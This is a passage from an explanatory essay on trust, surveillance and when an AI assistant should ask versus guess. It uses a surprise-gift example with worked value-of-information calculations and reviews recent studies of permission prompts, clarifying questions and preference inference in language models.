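Checking on someone may also change what they believe about how other people behave. Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs*, adds to the usual selfish and fair types "conformists", who behave well if they believe that enough others do. An employer who relies on strong incentives gives conformists reason to think that most people shirk, so they start shirking too. In the experiment reported in *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?* (2013), some employers saw how other workers had behaved before choosing a contract.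 Workers on a fixed wage put in nearly 50% more effort when the employer who chose it had this information than when the employer did not. An informed employer's choice of a fixed wage signalled a belief, based on how others had behaved, that workers could be trusted.

### When clear terms build trust

There is also good evidence that formal agreements can support trust. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger found that formal contracts and cooperative relationships between firms tended to support each other, which WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* presents as a challenge to what social scientists had assumed. When terms are clear, people know their roles and what to expect, so they have fewer accidental failures to forgive. They can also learn about each other while working through the details.

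Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, because contracts both control people and coordinate them. "The entrance on Mill Road is closed, so use the north car park" is coordination, because it helps Ben do what he already wants to do. "Send me a photo when you get there" is closer to control, since it is mainly useful if he might not go. If a term would still be useful when both people were completely certain of each other's goodwill, it is there for coordination and should do trust little harm. A Thursday message to confirm the time meets this condition, since even devoted people forget things.

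### When an assistant checks on someone else

An assistant makes checking so easy that Ana may do it without deciding to. Suppose it sends a confirmation request to everyone in her calendar the day before an appointment. Ben learns little about her opinion of him, because the plumber got the same message. In Herold's model, a clause reveals doubt only if confident people would have left it out. This is why people rarely resent a dentist's reminder. It would be different if Ben found out that Ana had switched the requests on for him alone, or that the assistant had done so after noticing that he was late twice in March.

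Blanket checking has its own drawbacks, though. Ana can no longer see that Ben is reliable, as she could when nobody could have checked on him. She also loses the chance to make the gesture that worked best in Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment, which was to have the power to threaten and not use it. If Ben knows that Ana could open the shared calendar to see whether he was really at work but doesn't, her restraint is evidence of trust that she could not have given him before the calendar existed.

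Checking in secret would avoid insulting Ben, but Ana would then be relying on him not knowing, so the arrangement would fail Baier's test even if he never found out. An assistant that starts tracking because Ana asked it to "look after Friday" makes the babysitter's mistake.

Sometimes Ana should check anyway. If the appointment is for an operation with a six-month waiting list, missing the lift would be far worse than irritating Ben, and he would probably agree. He might prefer a backup plan to carrying the whole risk himself. Ana should still weigh the loss of trust, but it is small when she is obviously checking because of the stakes and not because she doubts his character.

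### When an assistant asks its user for permission

Ana's relation to her own assistant is different. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, many philosophers deny that we trust a chair when we sit on it, because trust concerns goodwill and not mere dependence. Whether an AI assistant can have goodwill is disputed, but Ana doesn't need to settle that before letting it pay her bills. She needs to know whether it pays the right ones, and she can check without making the payments any less valuable.

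*The Value of Trust*, a chapter in a philosophy book on trust, argues that trust should normally follow the evidence, so that people trust only the trustworthy. This is a good rule for assistants, especially where errors are serious. Ana's confidence in a program's competence can grow with every payment she inspects, provided the program behaves the same way when she isn't inspecting. Her trust in Ben's goodwill can't grow through inspection, because part of what he gives her is that he would have come without being watched.

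Too many checks can defeat their purpose by wearing out the user's attention. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the permission requests it showed them. Nearly all the requests may have been harmless, or people may have stopped reading them, and the approval rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose Ana's assistant asks for approval 50 times a week and one request contains a mistake. If she skims the requests, she might have a 20% chance of catching it. If the assistant asked only about the five riskiest actions, she might read those properly and catch 90% of the mistakes among them. Even if there is only an 80% chance that the mistake is among those five, she would catch it 72% of the time, with a tenth of the interruptions.

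Experienced users seem to move in this direction on their own. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without case-by-case approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Instead of approving each step, they apparently watched and stepped in. People who stay with a tool for hundreds of sessions may have been more confident to begin with, so this doesn't prove that experience caused the difference.

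Involving users does not guarantee that they trust the right things, either. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. Taking part in the execution helped when the plan was good, but people readily trusted plans that were merely plausible. If Ana approves a sensible-looking plan to pay "the usual plumber", she may feel that she has checked it without having looked at the account number, which was what needed checking.

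## When should an assistant ask anyway, and how?

An assistant that never asked Ben anything would sometimes help Ana buy him the wrong present, and one that always asked would spoil some of the right ones. Decision theory gives a rule for choosing between these two mistakes. The assistant should ask only if the answer will improve its decision, on average, by more than the question costs:

**Ask if** value of information > cost of interrupting + (chance that asking spoils the good × worth lost if it does)

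For most questions the last term is zero, and the remaining terms give something close to a rule that engineers have used since the 1990s. Ben's birthday is different, because a question that takes him two seconds to answer could still spoil much of his present.

### The rule in numbers

Suppose the right present is worth 100 to Ben and a wrong one 20, and Ana's assistant is 70% confident that binoculars are right. Buying them without asking is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 on average. If Ana asks, Ben gets the right present, which is worth 100 if he doesn't mind the question, but only 60 if asking spoils 40 of its value.

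The value of information is 100 − 76 = 24. Ignoring the interruption, asking is better if the chance of spoiling the present, multiplied by 40, is less than 24, which means a chance below 60%. At 95% confidence, guessing is worth 96 and the answer can add only 4, so asking is better only if the chance of spoiling the present is below 10%. If asking is certain to spoil the present, guessing is better whenever the assistant is more than 50% confident.

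| Confidence in the guess | Worth of guessing | Value of information | Ask if the chance of spoiling is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 100% |
| 70% | 76 | 24 | 60% |
| 85% | 88 | 12 | 30% |
| 95% | 96 | 4 | 10% |

If the interruption reduces the value of asking by 4, the limit at 70% confidence falls from 60% to 50%, and at 95% confidence asking is never worthwhile. People also sometimes name presents they turn out not to want. If Ben's answer is right only nine times in ten, asking is worth 92 before any damage, and the limit at 70% confidence falls from 60% to 40%.

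The least certain number here is the 40. No experiment has measured it, and the small effect of surprise on gratitude suggests the loss may be much smaller for many recipients. If it is below 24, an assistant that is 70% confident should ask even when it is sure the question will do some damage. The 70% also has to be accurate. If the assistant is actually right only half the time, its guesses are worth 60, no more than asking a question that is certain to spoil the present.

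### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An early version of the rule came from LookOut, a calendar assistant that worked inside Microsoft's email program. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how it read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or drafted the appointment without asking.

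LookOut chose the option with the highest average value to the user, given that probability. Horvitz's method needs a value for each option when the user wants the service and another when she doesn't. For example:

| | She wants it | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if the probability is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 87.5%, and act if it is higher. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability before opening one. LookOut also let users set the thresholds themselves.

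Horvitz pointed out that asking before doing something the user wants is usually worth less than simply doing it. If asking also spoils the thing itself, his method would count that damage by lowering the value of asking further. Suppose an assistant could arrange a surprise outing for Ana, and being asked first lowers its worth to her from 0.9 to 0.5. The assistant should then ask only if the probability that she wants one is between 37.5% and about 58%. It should sometimes act without asking when Horvitz's program, LookOut, would still have checked. But Horvitz described the drawback of a question as possibly bothering a user needlessly, which made sense for LookOut, since confirming an appointment doesn't make it worse.

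As a fourth option, he recommended doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. The equivalent for Ben might be a good bottle of wine, worth 70 to him whatever else he wants. The wine would be better than the binoculars if the assistant were less than 62.5% confident that he wanted them, and nobody would have to ask him anything.

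### What clarifying questions cost in recent models

Later researchers put the same choice into a more general framework, the *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In this game, a person and a helper both aim to get the person what she wants, but only she knows what that is. The helper has to learn it from what she says and does, and it can choose to ask her a question as one of its moves.

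Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language-model assistant on this basis. It lists several things the user might mean, predicts how she would answer a question in each case, and estimates how much better it could then act. It asks when this improvement outweighs the burden of the question. In one test, assistants prepared meals for simulated people with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other people's preferences, the new assistant satisfied 56–59% of the simulated people's preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

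In another of their tests, on ambiguous questions, a message incurred a penalty only above a word limit, and the penalty rose with the message's length. In one setting, the limit was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. "What would you like for your birthday?" has seven words and "binoculars" is one, so the exchange that might spoil Ben's present would have incurred no penalty.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove that information never makes a good decision-maker worse off on average, setting aside what it takes to get it, because the assistant could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. They state that the proof assumes a question changes only what the assistant knows, not the worth of each action. This assumption fails for Ben, because if Ana asks what he wants and then ignores his answer, he still knows that she asked.

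Assistance games can still be useful for presents. The state of the game can include the whole conversation, so a designer could make a present worth less if the conversation contains a question about it, much as Sen included who chose each chair in his garden party example. But the designer has to add this loss to the model explicitly, because the usual measures of the downside of asking leave it out.

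In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtract a fixed penalty for each question to represent the user's time and effort. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons. The method accounts for the stakes, so a correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. But within any one setting every question gets the same penalty, so "Aisle or window?" would be penalized as much as "Would you like a surprise party?"

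*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) accounts for the drawbacks of asking and searching in more detail. In its model, several agents work for one busy person, and each can search its records for a missing fact or ask her. The model assigns separate penalties for delay, searching, notifying her of a question and the time she spends answering. On simulated tasks, the paper's method had penalties 18–31% lower on average than those of three standard rules for when to ask.

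Searching is useful for presents, because an assistant can look through Ana's old messages without Ben noticing. But each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point the assistant should stop looking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ben has mentioned what he wants somewhere in the messages, and that a search has a 60% chance of finding such a remark if it exists. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance.

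Wang and colleagues let an agent submit a question, keep searching, and withdraw the question without further penalty if it finds the answer first. They also show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the reply may arrive while it works. Both practices can spoil a surprise. Once Ben has read the question, withdrawing it doesn't help, so the assistant should finish searching before anyone asks him.

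People follow a similar rule when they decide whether to ask. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) gave 120 people instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask which cabinet. Their ratings were about 20 points higher when there was more than one cabinet, but no higher for three cabinets than for two. Ratings were also about 4 points higher when a mistake would be costly, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. In another experiment, 125 people played a bartender. They asked customers about their preferences more often when they were unsure what the customers liked and the list of drinks was long.

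These results suggest that people weigh, at least roughly, how uncertain they are against how bad a mistake would be. But the pot is equally useful whether or not anyone asked about the cabinet, so the experiments don't show how well people account for the harm that asking can do.

### Less direct questions

Ana could also ask Ben a less direct question. Suppose it raises her assistant's confidence from 70% to 85% and lowers the present's value by 5. The result is 88 − 5 = 83, compared with 76 for guessing and 60 for a direct question that is certain to spoil the present. The direct question is better only if its chance of spoiling the present is below 42.5%. With these values, each percentage point of confidence adds 0.8, so a less direct question that lowers the value by 5 is better than guessing only if it raises confidence by more than about six points.

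Often the easiest change is to ask somebody else. Ben's sister may know that he has been looking at binoculars, and he learns nothing if she keeps quiet. Ana still decides what to do with the information, so the present remains partly her idea. But his sister's information may be out of date, or she may describe what she would like him to want. She may also ring him to check, and then he gets the direct question after all, from someone who has no reason to ask it carefully. He might also be happy for the two of them to discuss his hobbies but not his health, because some subjects are too private to discuss behind his back.

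Ana could instead ask Ben what to avoid. If she asks, "Is there anything you really don't want this year?", he learns that she is thinking about his birthday, which he expected, but not what he will get. Suppose his answer rules out presents that made up half of the assistant's 30% doubt. Its confidence in the binoculars then rises from 70% to 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or about 82%. This kind of question is most useful for avoiding a terrible present and least useful when Ana has no good idea to begin with, since there are thousands of things Ben doesn't want. It can also give the present away if it is too specific, as with "You don't already have binoculars, do you?"

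A long wish list reveals more about Ben's taste and still leaves the choice to the giver. If he lists 20 things he would like equally, he can't tell which one is in the parcel, and by Ely and colleagues' measure almost all of that surprise remains. But he gives up the chance of receiving something he had never thought of. A short list removes more of the surprise, and an old one may include things he has since bought.

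Some givers also don't want to use a list. Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Digital Gifting Through Messengers Across Cultures*, interviewed 26 university students in South Korea, China and Japan. KakaoTalk, the main messaging service in South Korea, has wish lists and automatic gift suggestions, but the Korean students often avoided both. They preferred to show some thought by choosing something that fitted a remark or situation they remembered. If Ana feels the same way, a list may be more useful to her assistant as evidence of what Ben likes than as a catalogue to order from.

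*Standing permission* is consent given in advance to a kind of act, without settling any particular instance. In January, Ana might tell her assistant that it can plan up to four Saturdays a year for her, each costing no more than £150 and none involving heights. She would then know that surprises will come, but not when or what they will be. On any given Saturday she would put the chance of one at 4 in 52, or about 8%, so a planned Saturday would still surprise her.

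Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, suggest something similar for privacy settings. They argue that constant questions annoy people and push them into accepting the defaults, whatever they prefer. A program could instead predict a user's wishes from those of similar users, and skip the question if she had agreed to let it decide. It would still ask in sensitive situations or when the prediction was doubtful.

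But permission can go out of date. Ana may hurt her knee in March and forget that she agreed to hill walks in January. If she agreed by clicking through a long set-up screen, she may never have thought about it. An assistant can reduce both risks by keeping the permission narrow and asking her to renew it on a fixed date, so that she can't infer from the request that a surprise is coming.

An assistant can also act first and ask afterwards. In one version of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, the user could correct a wrong answer. Their assistant then asked fewer questions beforehand, because a correction was often just as informative, while the other methods they tested asked more. Suppose Ben can exchange a wrong present for something worth 80 to him. A guess with 70% confidence is then worth 94 on average, so asking first makes sense only if the chance that it spoils the present is below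 15%, compared with 60% without the exchange.

Asking for feedback afterward doesn't spoil the surprise, but the answer may not be honest. If Ana asks Ben whether he liked the binoculars, he will probably say yes. She will learn more if she puts the receipt in the box and doesn't ask whether he used it. Feedback helps most with things that happen repeatedly, such as Saturday outings, because even an honest answer about his fortieth birthday can improve only later birthdays.

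A hint goes in the other direction, from the person who wants something to the person who might provide it. If Ana says that the peonies are out early this year, Ben can take it as a remark about the weather or as a suggestion. If he buys some, they can both treat the flowers as mostly his idea. But the less a hint sounds like a request, the easier it is to miss. If Ben's assistant noticed the hint and explained it to him, Ana might as well have asked for the flowers.

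### Asking whether to ask

So far the assistant has had to estimate the chance that a question would spoil the present. It could instead ask Ben whether he likes surprises, but that question can give away a surprise too.

How much it reveals depends on when people ask it. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 5% chance that Ana is planning a party. He also thinks there is a 50% chance that she would ask about surprises if she were planning one, and a 2% chance that she would ask otherwise. When she asks, the probability of a party rises to:

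(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 57%

If Ben's assistant asks every new user the same question on the first day, along with questions about seat preferences and allergies, the probability stays at 5% because the question would have come anyway, like the dentist's reminder.

Asking Ben whether he minds questions about surprises seems to start a regress, since someone could ask whether he minds that question too, but the amount at stake is limited. In the example with 70% confidence, suppose there is a 50% chance that asking would spoil the present. Asking directly is worth 80 on average and guessing is worth 76, so the assistant should ask. If it first knew whether asking would spoil the present, it could guess if so and ask if not, for an average of (76 + 100) ÷ 2 = 88, so finding out is worth at most 88 − 80 = 8.

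Asking whether the question about surprises would do harm can't be worth more than 8 points either, because the answer can only help the assistant decide whether to pursue those 8 points. Each further question also takes more of Ben's attention and makes him more suspicious, so there is rarely a reason to go beyond one early, general question.

Once it is too late to ask that question harmlessly, the assistant has to use other evidence. Ana may remember that Ben loved a surprise trip two years ago, or that he once left a surprise party after twenty minutes. Ben may also have said, when a friend got engaged in front of a stadium crowd, that he would have hated it.

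### Norms about asking

How much harm a question does also depends on what people around the asker think of asking. Psychologists have studied this mostly through *social support*, the comfort and practical help that people get from those close to them. *Culture and Social Support*, a review by Kim, Sherman and Taylor, concluded that Asians and Asian Americans are more reluctant than European Americans to ask explicitly for support because they worry more that asking could harm their relationships.

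Taylor, Welch and colleagues tested whether asking for support is itself stressful in *Cultural Differences in the Impact of Social Support*. They told 81 students in California, about half of them Asian or Asian American and half European American, that they would have to do mental arithmetic and give a speech. Before starting, some students wrote a letter asking someone close to them for advice and support (*explicit support*). Others wrote about a group they belonged to and what it meant to them, without mentioning the task (*implicit support*). A control group recommended places for a campus tour. Everyone then had to count backwards from 2,083 in steps of 13 while the experimenter urged them to go faster, and speak for five minutes about why they would make a good administrative assistant.

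| Change in distress (standardised) | Asked for support | Thought about their group | Campus tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Asian American students | 0.63 | −0.28 | −0.19 |
| European American students | −0.44 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Asian and Asian American students who had asked for support became more distressed than those who had only thought about their group. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, showed a similar pattern. European Americans showed the opposite tendency, but the differences in their distress were small enough to be due to chance.

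Each cell of the table had only about 13 students, and several important comparisons narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Asian and Asian American students also did no better after thinking about their group than after describing the campus, so the experiment is better evidence that asking was stressful for them than that implicit support helped. They also wrote the letters just before the task, so they experienced the asking without getting any of the help.

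In two studies, *Interpreting a Helping Hand* (2013) found that Asian Americans had better outcomes when they received help without asking for it, while for European Americans, whether they had asked made little difference. These findings may not justify having an assistant in Tokyo anticipate more and ask less than one in Chicago.

But helpers in Japan may be waiting to be asked. Hashimoto, Ohashi and Yamaguchi asked 118 Japanese and 52 European American students what they would do if someone close to them had a very stressful experience (*Solicitation matters*). Without an explicit request for help, 33% of the Japanese students and 88.5% of the Americans said they would help. When the person had asked, most students in both groups said they would help, and the difference disappeared. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 183 Japanese students recalled a real case, and most of those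 who answered had not received an explicit request.

Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that potential helpers hold back because they expect unrequested help to embarrass the other person. If so, someone may be unwilling to ask her friends for help they would gladly give, while they don't offer it for fear of embarrassing her. A hint might also fail, since her friends can't be sure that she wants them to act on it. Her assistant could help her word a request that is easy to refuse.

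These findings are a poor basis for treating people according to their nationality. The first two experiments studied Asians living in the United States and Asian Americans, and the third asked students in Japan to predict their own behaviour. The Japanese students in the comparison were mostly men, and the Americans were mostly women. Support for someone in trouble also differs from a birthday present. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, asking was a burden on the students who asked, while Ana's question would mainly be a burden on Ben, who has to answer it.

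Lee and colleagues' interviews also show how much norms vary between neighbouring countries and between occasions. The Japanese students worried that a personal present might offend, since cosmetics, for example, could seem to criticise someone's make-up. For casual occasions, these students often sent a coffee voucher, much as LookOut showed the whole week when the day was uncertain. Korean students sent each other small presents during ordinary chats. In China, students avoided sending formal gifts online but sent digital red envelopes of money as a game among friends. An assistant can use such customs as a first guess, but it should soon give more weight to information about Ben himself.

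### When the rule says ask

An assistant should ask when a mistake would be serious enough, even if the question is certain to spoil the surprise. Suppose Ana is planning a surprise dinner, and a dish that triggers an allergy would be worth −10,000 instead of 20. At 99% confidence that the dish is safe, guessing is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1, compared with 60 for asking. The assistant would have to be more than 99.6% sure for guessing to be better.

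A question that prevents an accident rarely spoils the evening. Ana can send the same allergy question to all the guests, ask Ben months earlier, or ask someone who cooks for him. Ben won't learn from "Are you allergic to anything?" that there will be a dinner on Friday.

An assistant should usually ask before spending a large sum too, but often it can ask someone other than the person being surprised. If Ana's assistant finds a £3,000 trip to Lisbon, it should check with Ana, who is paying, and Ben need not hear about it. This is harder if the money comes from a joint account. Ana and Ben could agree in advance that either of them may spend up to some limit on a surprise, and that they will discuss anything above it. Ana can also set a budget for her own secret Saturday without learning what it will pay for.

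An assistant should ask before doing something irreversible, because nobody can correct a wrong guess afterwards. It might reasonably guess about a jacket that Ben can return, but it shouldn't guess whether he would like Ana to sell his old bicycle to make room for a new one. Sometimes it can avoid having to ask by making the act reversible. If it books a hotel with free cancellation and Ana tells Ben a week before they leave, the surprise ends a week early, but he can still say no.

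When an act involves someone's body or a large part of their time, the calculation isn't enough. Suppose Ana is 99.9% sure that Ben would enjoy a tattoo, a genetic test or a week's sailing for which she has arranged leave with his employer. The rule might allow her assistant to go ahead, but these are Ben's decisions, and even a correct prediction that he would say yes is not his consent. The same is true of a friend the assistant wants to sign up for a weekend of childcare while Ana and Ben are away. Asking her won't spoil anything for them, so there is no reason not to.

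Ben's estranged brother is a harder case. Inviting him to the party without warning Ben could ruin the evening for both men, and neither Ana nor her assistant could undo it. Ana could keep the invitation mostly her own idea by asking Ben in the summer, long before any party, whether he would like to be in touch with his brother again. If he says yes, she still has to ask the brother, but she can avoid mentioning the party or its date to Ben. If he says he doesn't know, she should probably leave his brother off the guest list.

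## How well can an assistant infer wishes nobody has stated?

If asking Ben would spoil too much, Ana's assistant has to work out what he wants from what he has said and done. This evidence is easy to misread because people's behaviour often has little to do with what they would love to be given. Recent tests suggest that assistants do fairly well when a person's history clearly shows a preference, but much worse with passing remarks and background details, which are often all a giver has.

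### From evidence to a guess

The assistant first collects evidence, including Ben's remarks and purchases, what he has returned, how he reacted to earlier presents, and what he admires but never buys. It then lists several wishes that could explain the evidence and estimates how likely each observation would be if each wish were the real one. An observation is strong evidence for a wish only if that wish makes it much more likely than the others do. If Ben leafs through a wildlife magazine at the dentist's, that is almost no evidence of what he wants, because he would probably do it whatever he wanted.

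Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses. Either Ben wants binoculars so that he can watch birds, or he likes slow days by the water and the binoculars only caught his eye. Few people want binoculars, so it starts by giving the first hypothesis a probability of 20%. It has three observations:

| Observation | How likely if he wants binoculars | How likely if he wants days by the water | Probability afterwards that he wants binoculars |
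|---|---|---|---|
| In March, at the lake, he said he would love a pair | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% |
| In June he spent ten minutes trying pairs in a shop and bought none | 0.5 | 0.1 | 79% |
| In August Ana's father lent him a pair for a week, and he never opened the case | 0.2 | 0.6 | 56% |

For example, the first update gives (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 43%, which is the starting point for the second.

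Both hypotheses imply that Ben enjoys being at the lake, so the assistant could suggest a present that suits him either way, such as a morning at a wetland reserve with a guide who lends out binoculars. Suppose the morning is worth 80 to him if he wants binoculars and 75 if he doesn't, while a pair of his own is worth 100 if he wants them and 20 if he doesn't. After June, the binoculars are the better present, averaging 83 against 79, but after August they average only 64 against 78. They are better only if the assistant is more than 73% confident that he wants them.

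The result depends heavily on which hypotheses the assistant thought of. If the borrowed binoculars were an old pair weighing over a kilo, Ben might have left them in the case even if he badly wanted a light pair. The August observation would then be equally likely whether or not he wanted one, and the probability would stay at 79%.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose assistant weighs the value of each question, represent the assistant's uncertainty about a user in two ways. In the first, the assistant holds a few complete profiles of the user, each with a probability. In the second, it assigns a probability to each possible preference, and the user's real profile can be any combination of them. The second suits Ben better if he wants both the binoculars and the quiet mornings, but it treats the preferences as independent, so the assistant can't learn about one from another.

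### Why behaviour misleads

Politeness can make an observation seem like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose Ben went into the shop in June only because Ana suggested it. He might then have tried on a few pairs just to be polite, so the chance of his doing so without wanting any rises from 0.1 to perhaps 0.4, which lowers the final probability from 56% to 24%. For the same reason, thanking someone for a present is weak evidence of liking it. Returning the present is usually better evidence of disliking it, because people rarely take the trouble to return something they like unless it doesn't fit.

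Purchases can also mislead an assistant about what someone wants. Ben buys £8 wine, but on his budget he would do so even if he preferred the £40 kind. He orders many dinosaur books, but they are for his nephew. He may order the same curry every Friday mostly out of habit.

A preference can also change after years of consistent behaviour. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone, included a traveller who had mostly chosen window seats but recently switched to aisle seats. In other tasks, the user asked for something that went against an old pattern, such as a premium ride when they normally took the cheapest. The assistants matched the user's wishes less well in both kinds of task than in the test as a whole, although they carried out the actions about as well.

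Presents are also difficult because the best one may be something the recipient would never buy themselves. If Ben thinks good binoculars are an extravagance, his purchases show only what he allows himself. The things he admires without buying may be more informative, but they are ambiguous, since he may not want them. The assistant can look for signs that Ben is making do. If he has bought a £5 plastic pair or keeps borrowing bird guides from the library, he probably wants something better than he will buy himself.

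Even a deliberate choice can have several explanations. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) includes a conversation in which an assistant suggests four video games, three of them with pixel art. The user picks the fourth and says the others don't appeal. The intended inference is that the user dislikes pixel art, but the assistant had also praised the fourth game's open world, so the user may just like open worlds. A second choice between two open-world games, one with pixel art and one without, would help show which explanation is right.

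The most useful clue to a wish may not resemble it. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can infer someone's personality from conversations about work and hobbies, then comfort them after a bad experience in a way that suits that personality. It found that existing personalisation methods relied largely on surface similarity, and that fine-tuning mostly reinforced this. An assistant with the same weakness might search Ana's messages for "binoculars" and miss that Ben gets up at six on holiday to sit outside alone. However, the test's correct answers are based on average links between personality and ways of handling emotion, which may not hold for Ben.

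Assistants also seem to favor typical options when they choose for people. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) gave language models a list of a person's past choices and had them pick new items from 150 options. Using such agents made people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. That may do little harm when someone wants a film for the evening, but if Ana's present to Ben would suit any outdoorsy man of forty, it is poor evidence that she knows him.

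### How well current systems do

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on planning trips for a simulated traveller who reveals preferences gradually and indirectly. For example, a traveller who wants direct flights might say that they prefer short journeys because their schedule is packed. For each part of the trip, such as the flight or the hotel, a model scored 1 for the best option, 0.8 for another suitable one and 0 for anything else. GPT-4o had the highest average score (0.33), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.32) and Claude 4 Sonnet (0.31). Every model uncovered less than 30% of the preferences through its own questions.

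When Qian and colleagues let the models offer several options and counted only the best, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71 because its options covered more possibilities. The share of the traveller's preferences it learned fell from 27% to 15%. Ana can't use this approach for Ben's birthday if she is buying him only one present.

Newer models still have trouble telling which details they can infer and which they need to ask about. Ning and colleagues gave seven models a log of 3,051 things that a fictional user had done on his phone, followed by 130 incomplete requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The log shows which restaurant he usually books, but the model has to ask how many people are coming. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 48% of the tasks without any error. The other models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen 3.8)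 completed between 26% and 39%. Opus 5 carried out 92% of the required actions and got 76% of the inferable details right, but only 51% of those it had to ask about.

The models often didn't ask for details that only the user could supply. Claude Opus 5 requested 44% of them, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 11%. Sometimes a model noticed the gap and guessed, and sometimes it missed the gap and booked a trip for whatever dates the app had already filled in. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for gaps and ask before starting, it requested 85% of the missing details instead of 26%, and completed 54% of the tasks instead of 39%. But the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60% to 42%. With Ben's present, some extra questions like these could have given the surprise away.

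Other researchers have tried to train models to look for the wish behind a remark. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, give the example of someone who dislikes sharing a live location but wants to keep the family updated. Sending a map pin on each arrival respects the person's words but still builds up a log of movements, which a private person might dislike just as much. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on reasoning about such cases, with a critique of each step. Its accuracy at following preferences rose from 23% to 85% on their own test and from 38% to 69% on an older one. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 83% and 67%, so the critiques added little on this measure.

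Rewarding depth is risky, though. Language models helped write these cases and annotated the reasoning, so a high score shows that the trained model's interpretation of what people deeply want matches another model's. The person may only have been worried about the phone's battery. An assistant that treats its own interpretation as the user's real wish is privately deciding what someone wants, which OpenAI's Model Spec warns against.

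### Remembering a remark and using it

To act on something a user said months earlier, an assistant has to store it, find it again and see that it matters. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) planted 1,000 preferences in the histories of 50 fictional users and tested whether assistants remembered each one and, separately, whether they used it. For a pollen allergy, they asked directly in one test whether the user had any seasonal allergies. In the other, they asked for help planning a spring picnic, without mentioning allergies, and checked whether the answer took the allergy into account.

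The researchers also varied how the preference came up. Some users stated it outright. Others showed it through behaviour, for instance by describing watery eyes on windy days and asking for tablets that wouldn't make them sleepy. In the third version it was a side detail in another task, such as an email the user wanted polished. The table gives the results for models that could read the whole history, with percentages of preferences:

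| Model | Recalled if stated | Recalled if shown by behaviour | Recalled if a side detail | Used if a side detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 11 | 9 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 61 | 37 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100 | 81 | 56 | 38 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 99 | 80 | 49 | 43 |

Three of the four models had by far the most trouble recalling side details, which could make them worse at choosing presents, because a thoughtful giver often relies on such details. Even when users stated preferences outright, Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on only about two-thirds of the ones it could recall. Across the 16 systems in the study, models were worst at using preferences related to health and therapy, where a mistake could do the most harm.

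Feng and colleagues then examined 722 cases in which one memory system, Mem0, had recalled a preference but not used it. Giving the model the relevant conversation fixed 31% of them, so in those cases the search had failed. Better search would therefore solve less than a third of the problem. Another 53% were fixed only when the researchers stated the preference itself, and in the remaining 16% the model ignored the preference even then.

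Longer histories make unstated wishes harder to infer. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports results on preferences that users showed only through behaviour and choices. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6 with a history of 32,000 tokens (roughly, short words or parts of words) and 41.4 with 128,000. A new memory method built on a much smaller model scored 62.9 and 51.9 at the same lengths.

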